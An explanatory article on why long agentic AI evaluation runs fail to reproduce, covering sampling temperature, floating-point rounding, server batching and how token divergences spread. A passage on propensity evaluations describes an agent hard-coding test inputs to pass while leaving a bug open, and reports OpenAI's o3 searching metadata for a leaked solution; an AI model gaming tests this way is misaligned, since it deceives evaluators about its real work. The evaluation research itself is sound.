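# Small Numerical Perturbations and the Reproducibility of Long Agentic Evaluation Runs

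## What a long agentic evaluation run is and what reproducing it means

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and gets a score. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers use these tests to find out what a language model can do and how it tends to behave. Two attempts at the same task, by the same model with the same settings, usually take different paths, and sometimes one succeeds and the other fails. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most systems pick their words partly at random. Tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic add to it, because they can change a word the model produces. How reliable a score is depends on how far such differences spread. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with small differences in the atmosphere, and have developed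 tools that evaluators might borrow.

### The agent loop

A small coding task, simplified from an example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, shows how a run works. A web application lets people log in with an empty password, and the agent has to fix this security hole. Two tests decide the score, one checking that the application rejects an empty password and the other that it rejects a missing one.

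A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To work on the login bug, it needs a scaffold, the software that builds its prompts, executes its tool calls and returns the results. A model working in steps this way is an agent. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so changing either one changes the test.

A run on the login task goes roughly like this:

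1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the bug report. The model receives it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely next token.
3. The software picks one token using the logits and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes fresh logits for the longer text, the software picks again, and so on until the message is complete.
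4. The message contains a tool call, say a request to read the file with the login code. The scaffold executes the call and adds the file's contents to the context, which is all the text the model has to work from.
5. The model produces its next message from the longer context. This one might edit the file, and the one after that might run the tests.
6. When the model declares the work finished, or hits a limit on steps, a grader runs the two tests on the final code and records a pass or a fail.

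A run is everything from the first prompt to the final score. Fixing the login bug might take a handful of steps. Serious evaluations are much longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes records that each hold the equivalent of dozens of pages of text.

The full sequence of tokens in a run is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trajectory of a run with K steps as

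τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening prompt, G is what the model generates at each step, R is what the environment sends back, and ⊕ means joining end to end. The tool results belong in the trajectory because they shape the model's next message just as its own earlier words do. The formula fits scaffolds that only ever add to the context. Some scaffolds shorten or summarise a long context along the way, and then the model works from an edited version of its own history.

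### Temperature, and why one token matters

Step 3 hides a choice about randomness. The software first turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model has begun its first message on the login bug with "I will", and the leading candidates for the next token are "read" with a logit of 12.0, "search" with 11.9 and "run" with 9.0. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 51%, 46% and 3%. At a temperature of 0.5 the figures are 55%, 45% and 0.1%, so lowering the temperature moves probability towards the top. With random sampling, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, and two runs can easily part ways right here.

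At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest logit. With the logits in the example, that is always "read". This removes the random draw, but it doesn't guarantee that the same prompt will give identical logits on every run. If the gap between the top two logits (the logit margin) is small enough, a rounding error can swap their order and change which token is chosen.

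Whatever the reason for a changed token, its effects don't stop there. A language model computes each set of logits from the entire text so far, so the probability of a sequence that the model writes is a product of conditional terms:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token after the first appears behind the bar in every later term. Swap "read" for "search", and the model computes all its later logits from a different text. Many of the later tokens may still come out the same, but nothing forces them to. (In an agent run the tool results enter the conditions too, though the environment supplies them.)

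On the login bug, the run that starts with "read" might open the login file, find the faulty check and repair it. The run that starts with "search" might search the whole project for the word "password" and find a second check in the code for resetting passwords. After that, the two runs have different tool results in their contexts as well as different words. The second run might repair both checks, or it might repair only the wrong one and fail.

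Two runs can also reach the same score by different paths. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures outcome consistency, which is whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at a task, separately from trajectory consistency, which is whether it takes similar actions each time. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

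### From single runs to a reported score

Evaluators rarely care about one bug. They collect many tasks into a benchmark, and one run on every task makes an evaluation pass, which gives one overall score. (Usage varies here. Anthropic calls a single run a "trial", while Bjarnason and colleagues also use "run" for a whole pass.)

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that the agent succeeds at a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate it by making m runs on each of N tasks, counting the successes cᵢ on task i, and averaging cᵢ/m over all tasks. If m is 1, the estimate is the fraction of tasks solved in a single pass. They say most researchers report this number. "Pass@1" can therefore refer to either the probability or a noisy estimate of it from a single pass, and readers can't always tell which one a paper means.

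The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% might solve the same half of the tasks on every run, or it might have an even chance on every task, and one evaluation pass can't distinguish the two cases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers there to draft US guidance on benchmark testing, says the difference matters in practice because a developer can work on a fixed set of failures but has no such target when the failures change from run to run.

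### Capability and propensity

Safety evaluators test agents for capabilities and propensities, and run-to-run variation matters differently for each. A capability evaluation tests whether an agent can do something, while a propensity evaluation measures how often it does something, usually something bad, without being made to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, roughly, as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model can have one without the other, as in the paper's example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

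An evaluator can use the login task to measure capability, by checking whether the agent can close the hole, or propensity, by checking how often it cheats. The agent might cheat by writing code that recognises the two test inputs and gives the expected answer while leaving the hole open for everyone else. The Alignment Forum essay *the case for evaluating model behaviors* describes the usual way to measure a propensity. The evaluator defines a judge of the behaviour (often another language model with written criteria), picks a range of situations to put the model in, and averages the judge's verdicts over them.

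The final code is often enough to judge capability, but judging propensity usually means reading the trajectory, because the behaviour may not show in the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI's model o3 tried, and failed, to solve a coding task by looking for a leaked solution in the metadata. Under pass/fail scoring, that run would look the same as an honest failure. Two runs can therefore agree perfectly on capability and still disagree on propensity, if their trajectories differ in ways the tests don't detect.

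Capability and propensity evaluations both estimate probabilities from a limited number of runs. One success does not always show a capability, because it may be luck, as the Princeton University researchers warn. The word "usually" in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's definition also implies a frequency.

Official guidance on long agentic evaluation runs is still patchy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, deals mostly with capability tests. It excludes propensity and agentic evaluations from its scope and refers readers to other documents for the agentic ones.

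### Three senses of reproduction

Suppose a second laboratory repeats an evaluation and announces that it has reproduced the result. It could mean any of the following:

- The rerun gave exactly the same output, token for token. This is bitwise reproduction.
- The rerun gave results consistent with the same distribution as the original's. This is statistical reproduction.
- The rerun supports the same conclusion, whatever happened to the individual numbers.

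Two runs of an evaluation can rank agents in the same order even when the scores and trajectories differ. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Agent X always solves 50 of them, never solves 30, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. Its expected score is 60, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2. Agent Y always solves 35, has an even chance on each of 10 and never solves the rest, so its expected score is 40. In one laboratory, X scores 62 and Y scores 41. In a second, they score 59 and 39, and every trajectory differs somewhere from its counterpart in the first laboratory.

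Bitwise reproduction has failed completely. Statistically the rerun is fine, since a gap of three points between two passes by X is about what chance alone would produce. The conclusion that X is the better agent also holds up. (Real evaluators don't know the success rate on each task, of course. They have to estimate it from repeated runs, and with only one or two runs almost any pair of results will look consistent.)

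A different conclusion might not hold in both laboratories. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any agent that scores 60 or more. Agent X would require them based on its score in the first laboratory but not in the second, although the agent is the same. Results can be statistically reproduced and still lead to different conclusions when a threshold is close to the expected score. A conclusion can also hold without statistical reproduction. If a third laboratory used a better scaffold and got 71 for X and 48 for Y, the score distributions would be different, but X would still be ahead.

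Bitwise reproduction is very useful for finding a bug in the scaffold or checking exactly what an agent did, but it is weaker evidence about the agent than its apparent strictness suggests. Replaying the pass that scored 62 gives 62 again, including the good luck on 12 of the 20 uncertain tasks, and gives no information about what a fresh pass would score.

These senses are close to the scheme in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020), where an experiment can be outcome, analysis or interpretation reproducible. Outcome reproducibility requires the same raw output. Analysis reproducibility allows a different output, provided the same analysis leads to the same interpretation. Interpretation reproducibility requires only the same conclusion. Analysis reproducibility differs slightly from statistical reproduction because it doesn't require the two sets of results to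 come from the same distribution. Gundersen also requires independent investigators to repeat the experiment, and sees little if any value in someone else running the same code on the same hardware.

The US National Academies define reproducibility more narrowly, as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, find this overly strict, since researchers with different code or data can still confirm a finding. Agent trajectories can differ even when the data, code and conditions are nominally the same. The hard part is then deciding how far apart two scores can be and still count as "consistent", which the National Academies' definition leaves open.

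### Why look to weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a possible model for this problem because forecasters make useful statements about a system whose exact path they can't predict. They can give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and anyone who keeps records can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast. Forecasters also run a computer model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points, as an ensemble, and see how far the results drift apart. Bjarnason and colleagues already borrow from this field when they write that one early token can create a "butterfly effect", but the mathematics may not carry over. The atmosphere changes continuously and follows known physical laws, whereas a trajectory advances one token at a time and nobody has comparable equations for where it goes next. Evaluators have the advantage that they can rerun the same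 task as often as their budget allows, while each day's weather happens only once.

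## How rounding and server batching change a model's output

Even at temperature 0, most servers don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. The logits vary slightly between requests because computers round the result of every addition, and the order of the additions depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation. Each number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets its size. A computer that kept three significant digits could store 1,230 as 1.23 × 10³ and 0.486 as 4.86 × 10⁻¹, but it would have to round 1,234 to 1,230.

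Take a = 1,230, b = 4 and c = 4, and add them on that computer in two ways:

- (a + b) + c: 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
- a + (b + c): 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

The first order loses both small numbers, while the second adds them together until their sum is large enough to affect the total. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by the researcher Horace He, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

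Real computers use binary digits. Language models mostly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which spends one bit on the sign, eight on the exponent and only seven on the digits after the leading 1. The older 32-bit format, FP32, has 23 bits for those digits. Counting the leading 1, that makes 8 significant bits against 24, or between two and three decimal digits against about seven. (FP16, another 16-bit format, has ten bits after the leading 1 but covers a smaller range of sizes.)

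Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that the order in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 are added changes the total in BF16. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer starts from 1 and adds them one at a time, the total rounds back to 1 each time because each number is less than half the gap. FP32 gives the same total in both orders.

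### How a busy server changes the sum

A common explanation for varying outputs is the parallel design of GPUs, the chips that run most language models. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and if it added their partial results in whatever order the threads finished, the total would vary at random. Yuan and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, which the Thinking Machines Lab essay quotes and disputes.

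Such random ordering comes from an operation called an atomic add, which includes every partial result but doesn't guarantee the order in which they are added. The forward pass of a language model (the calculation that turns a text into the next set of logits) usually contains no atomic adds. To show that parallel arithmetic can repeat exactly, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched the first bit for bit.

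The essay's own explanation runs as follows:

1. Given exactly the same input in exactly the same batch, a forward pass gives exactly the same logits every time.
2. Servers group requests into batches to save time, and the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in different orders for different batch sizes.
3. The batch size depends on how many requests reach the server at that moment.
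4. A user can't see or control the other requests. So the same prompt, sent twice, can get different logits and sometimes a different text.

On this account, the server is deterministic in the strict sense that replaying every user's requests in the same batches would produce the same answers. But most servers are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can depend on how many other requests are computed with it.

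Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the second step by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a block of 2,048 rows. Mathematically the other rows are irrelevant. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, and they differed by the same amount on every repeat. (The size of the gap is unusual. The terms in those sums are as large as a million and mostly cancel out, which makes rounding errors look enormous.)

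*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) also provides independent evidence for the first step. The study ran fixed texts through small models, twice alone and then once in a batch. The two solo passes gave the same top token in every valid test, but the batched pass sometimes gave a different one. If threads finishing in random order had caused the difference, the solo passes should have differed too.

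### Where the order changes

Three operations in a forward pass involve long sums, and the fastest way to organise each operation depends on the batch.

**Normalisation.** A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. At every layer, it rescales the list by dividing by its root mean square, which requires summing the squares of all the numbers. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute this sum for whole lists. With a small batch, there are more cores than lists, so engineers often split each list among several cores and combine the partial sums, which changes how the additions are grouped.

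Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. Kernels divide the result into rectangular tiles and give each core a tile, so each sum stays within one core. If the batch is too small to provide enough tiles, the kernel may split the sums across cores. It may also switch to hardware instructions suited to smaller tiles, which can add the products in a different order.

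In the attention step, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the sums get longer as the text does. When a model writes one token at a time, there is little other work to share out, so servers routinely split these long sums to keep the cores busy. If 1,000 earlier tokens are split into four pieces, each core takes 250, but a different batch might call for a different number of pieces. The way a server stores earlier tokens can also change how the sums are divided. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 and has to handle 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. Treating them separately takes three blocks plus two, while treating all 128 together takes only four.

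When a server splits one model across several GPUs, the GPUs must also add their partial results together. *Detent* (2026), a paper on making servers batch-invariant, describes how the software chooses the method for that sum based on how much data the batch sends.

Some changes in batch size have no effect on the output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports groups of batch sizes that gave identical outputs, apparently because the software added numbers in the same order for all of them. Using BF16 on one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two logits at over half of the positions in 256-token texts, but at none of the positions in 512-token texts. At 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap but a batch of 32 did not. Testing only 512-token texts would therefore have made the server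 look perfectly repeatable. They also found no differences in the calculations they checked on Apple's graphics hardware, so some existing software is batch-invariant without being advertised as such.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this affects text by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

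All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, 992 answers began giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The 1,000 answers comprised 80 different texts, so most of the variety must have come from later splits, mainly within the group of 992. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

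*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on one fixed prompt, run alone and in four kinds of batch, with a limit of 256 tokens. Only a batch of eight changed the answer, from token 58 onwards. When the sweep was repeated under tighter controls, the model gave the same answer in every condition. Batch effects therefore seem hard to reproduce, and one prompt on one model can't show how often they occur in general.

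### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured how benchmark scores vary with the hardware and batch size used to run a model. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. They ran each model on five mathematics and programming tests at temperature 0 under 12 runtime configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The prompts and model weights stayed the same throughout.

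The effects were largest on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and response length (in tokens) across the 12 configurations.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
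| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The figure of 9.15, which the paper's summary describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations is larger. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, though, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

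The texts changed far more than the MATH500 scores did. In BF16, 99.6% of that model's MATH500 answers differed among the 12 configurations, with the first divergence after about 65 tokens on average. In FP32, only a few percent differed (the paper gives both 2.2% and 5.8%), and those matched for about 1,800 tokens on average before diverging. A benchmark score can therefore be fairly stable even when the text of nearly every answer changes, provided the test has enough questions for answers that become correct to offset those that become incorrect.

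The configurations vary the hardware as well as the batch size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of batching. Extra precision helps with all the causes, though, because they all work through rounding. Running everything in FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

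### Why only near-ties flip

At temperature 0, larger rounding errors can overcome larger margins between the top two logits and change which token the model picks. Suppose rounding moves each logit by at most ε. In the worst case, the top logit falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so the margin shrinks by 2ε. If the original margin was larger than 2ε, the model still picks the same token.

In the earlier example of the login bug, "read" had a logit of 12.0, "search" 11.9 and "run" 9.0. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are spaced in steps of 0.0625. The nearest one to 11.9 is 11.875, so in BF16 "read" leads "search" by 0.125, or two steps. If errors lower "read" by one step and raise "search" by one, they tie. For "run" to tie with "read", the errors would have to total 3.

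Yuan and colleagues report a real case of almost exactly this size. Two answers to the same question diverged at a token where one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit margin of 0.125. The other configuration put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Measured numerical errors are large enough to change a model's top token. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares running prompts alone with running them in a batch of 50, both in BF16. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28 across prompts, and the top token changed on 1.0% of them.

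Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested whether the top token flips only at near-ties. They ran a half-billion-parameter model in FP16 at batch sizes of 1 and 32 and compared the results. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all with margins below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all positions had margins that small, and about 96% of those didn't flip. In a separate comparison of number formats, BF16 produced 320 flips, FP16 produced 45, and FP32 produced none.

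Larger models behave similarly, with one exception. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only those up to the first divergence. For four of the models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. For the fifth, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top 50, which is hard to explain by a small rounding error at a near-tie.

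### When temperature is above zero

With random sampling, a model doesn't always pick the most likely token, and a rounding error changes the odds of each token being picked. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these changes in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran questions from a general-knowledge test through four open models on four types of GPU, 50 times each, alongside randomly chosen questions in batches of 2 to 16. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, stopping where the outputs first diverged so that every comparison used the same preceding text.

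About 90% of the recorded token probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all the variation was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Within that range, the size of the variation didn't depend much on the probability and was similar across models and GPUs.

The logits themselves varied about equally everywhere, so the pattern comes from the formula that converts logits into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p at the rate

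dp/dz = p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If a logit rises by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only becomes 99.1%.

In the login bug example, suppose rounding raises the score of "search" by 0.1, making it equal to the score of "read". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "read" drops from 51% to 49%. If one run has this change and another doesn't, but both use the same random seed, they draw the same random number for this token. They choose different tokens only if that number falls in the small range that rounding has moved from one token to another, which happens about one time in 40. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee bitwise reproduction over thousands of tokens.

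Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding probably has a considerable effect on sampled text. That may be true of individual texts, but they measured probabilities, not scores. When runs use different seeds, a two-point shift in probability is minor next to the randomness of sampling. Such shifts would bias an average score only if they tended to favour better or worse answers, and nothing in the paper's data suggests that they do.

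Researchers also disagree about whether larger batches are worse. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical error size differed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Their methods differ enough that all three findings could be right for their own set-ups, but the disagreement means no batch size can be recommended as safe.

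### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Near-ties can therefore occur in the router as well as at the model's output. If the experts ranked eighth and ninth have almost equal scores, a rounding error can swap them, and a different set of weights then processes the token.

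Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, fed the same texts to that model through two software engines, one for training and one for generating text. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two engines' output probabilities, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a similar model without experts. When they forced the training engine to reuse the other engine's routing choices, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing explains most of the difference between the two models.

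Two separate engines differ more than two batch sizes do, so these numbers probably overstate the effect of batching. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) suggests that routing accounts for a larger share of token flips when the disturbance is smaller. When a model's weights were rounded to 4 bits to save memory, changes in routing accounted for 7–15% of token flips, compared with 48–66% when the weights were rounded less, to 8 bits. Batching disturbs a model in a different way, but if this trend carries over, changes in routing could be a major way that rounding errors change tokens.

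Other requests can also affect a mixture-of-experts model without any rounding. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if a system limits how many tokens each expert may take from a batch, other users' tokens can influence which experts are available. Higher precision wouldn't remove this dependence. The model in the Feynman test was a mixture of experts, which is one reason not to assume that its result of 80 texts in 1,000 is typical.

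### Commercial services

Outsiders can't see the batches on a commercial server, so they can measure how much its answers vary but can't tell why. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge whether documents about medical devices met given requirements. Suzuki reached each model by two routes, for a total of 14 deployments, and sent 70 prompts five times a day on two days. The output of every deployment varied on at least one prompt, and the verdict itself changed at least once in 12 of the 14.

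Most of this variation can't be attributed to rounding. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of 0 and four ignored the setting, so ordinary random sampling may explain their results. The two remaining deployments, both of Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted temperature 0. On the first day, the model's full output varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service but on only 2 through Amazon's. Its verdict changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. The model version and request settings were the same, which suggests that the difference came from how each company served the model.

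Suzuki tested that idea on a private server running the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, with eight senders submitting prompts at once. With batch invariance switched off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. With it switched on and everything else unchanged, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run that handled one request at a time. Suzuki's employer sells software for deterministic document assessment and so has an interest in the result, but the result agrees with what Thinking Machines Lab found on a different model.

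In safety tests, such changes matter most if they turn a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect from the mix of requests in a batch, in an experiment that could detect shifts of about 4.7 percentage points. A few individual responses did flip, more often towards the unsafe answer, and the candidate flips disappeared with batch-invariant kernels. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found a larger effect from changing the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The vulnerability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, enough to change how two models rank on a safety benchmark.

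## How a rounding difference grows into a different run

At temperature 0, a rounding error does not affect the text until it changes which token has the highest logit. Until then, it may grow, shrink or disappear inside the model. Once two runs produce different tokens, the agent may soon take different actions.

### Inside one forward pass

In a forward pass, the list of numbers for each token goes through dozens of layers. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made a tiny random change to the input of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and followed the change from layer to layer. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle ones and shrank in the last few.

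Within a layer, the attention step and the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, can both enlarge a change. Normalisation rescales the numbers, which removes some of the growth. Residual connections, which add each step's input back to its output, carry what remains into the next layer. In the middle layers, doubling the original change roughly doubled the result, except for the smallest changes, where rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic limited how small the result could be.

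Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied changes on the scale of rounding itself. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in FP32, and describe three regimes:

- **Constant.** Rounding removes a very small change completely, and the output stays the same bit for bit.
- **Chaotic.** A slightly larger change survives, but rounding errors decide what becomes of it. The output can move far more than the model's equations predict, and by about the same amount whatever the direction of the change.
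- **Signal-dominated.** A change that is large compared with rounding has roughly the effect that the equations predict, stronger in some directions than in others.

As the input moved in minute steps, the output stayed on long plateaus with rare jumps. Dividing each change in the output by the step that caused it gave a median of exactly zero for both models, but means from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. The means are this large because the jumps, though small, were divided by far smaller steps.

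The jumps were small next to a typical logit margin. The largest drift in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits, was between 0.0001 and 0.015 depending on the model and dataset, while the mean margin was between 0.54 and 0.98. This comparison is rough because hidden states and logits have different units, but the same table gives the smallest margin along each series of steps. For three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the smallest and mean margins agree to four decimal places, so the jumps barely moved the margin. For the fourth, the mean was 0.535 and the smallest was 0.504, which is still far from a tie.

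Islam and colleagues also mapped which token wins when the top two are almost tied. They altered the numerical input for the prompt "The capital of France is" until it produced a near-tie, then varied that input by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions. About 16% of neighbouring points had different winners, and the map broke up into roughly 800 separate regions. The maps show how erratic a model's choice becomes at a near-tie, but because the near-tie was created deliberately, they don't show how often one occurs.

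Flips happen mostly at near-ties, so the frequency of near-ties matters more than the size of the errors. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) concludes that the chance of a flip depends mainly on the distribution of margins. Consistent with this, Khan and R (2026) report in *Vega-Fafnir* that when they ran Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 by several mathematically equivalent methods, all 296 first divergences occurred at positions with a margin of 0.375 or less. Only 10.9% of all positions had margins that small, and the median margin was 3.12.

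### While the text is still the same

A rounding error made while processing one token can affect later tokens, even if it doesn't change the text. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which the attention step reads every time. Two runs with identical texts can therefore have slightly different caches.

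Khan and R measured how much this matters by using speculative decoding, in which a method that uses less compute guesses several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. This changes the order of the additions, as a change of batch size does. They gave the model the same text under speculative and ordinary decoding and counted how often the top token differed.

| What differed from ordinary decoding | Changed top tokens, out of 5,253 |
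|---|---|
| The current calculation only | 40 |
| The cache only | 42 |
| Both | 37 |

Errors inherited through the cache changed about as many tokens as new errors did, and the two together changed no more than either alone. In another test, Khan and R switched back to ordinary decoding at exactly the positions where speculative decoding would have picked a different token. They kept the old cache, and 49 of 100 texts still diverged, compared with 61 without the correction.

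They then applied the correction at every position with a small margin and also recomputed part of the cache. Recomputing the last 16 entries left 19 of 60 texts different, while recomputing the entries for all the generated text left none, so errors from more than 16 tokens back evidently still had an effect. The errors didn't seem to compound, though. Over the 128 tokens of each text, a token's position predicted flips no better than chance, whereas its margin predicted them almost perfectly.

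Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, nothing carried the change to the prompt forward, and the texts never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows, they often never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed. With windows large enough to keep the prompt in view, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward, but a medium-sized window wouldn't protect a real run in the same way, because the experiment altered only the prompt, while a server makes new rounding errors at every token.

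### How long two runs stay identical

A simple model describes how long two runs are likely to stay the same. Suppose that, as long as their texts match, the next token differs with probability h. The runs match on one token with probability 1 − h, on two with probability (1 − h)², and on n with probability

P(identical for n tokens) = (1 − h)ⁿ ≈ e^(−hn)

If h is 0.001, half of all pairs have split by about token 693, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693. The average first divergence comes at token 1,000, and only about 0.005% of pairs are still identical after 10,000 tokens. For a long agent run to have an even chance of matching over 50,000 generated tokens, h must be below 0.000014, or one flip in about 72,000 tokens.

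The model predicts Khan and R's results surprisingly well. The 37 changed tokens in the last row of the table give an h of 0.0070, so about 60% of texts should diverge within 128 tokens. In a separate experiment, 90 of 150 (60%) did. By token 64, the predicted figure is 36% and the measured figure is 32%.

Some of that agreement is luck, because h depends on the text. All 37 changed tokens came from school arithmetic problems, where only 41% of texts diverged. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, 81% and 74% of texts diverged. Working backwards from these rates gives an h of about 0.004 for the arithmetic and 0.013 and 0.010 for the science. Near-ties were also about twice as common in the science answers, where roughly 10% of positions had a margin of at most 0.25, compared with 5.6% in the arithmetic.

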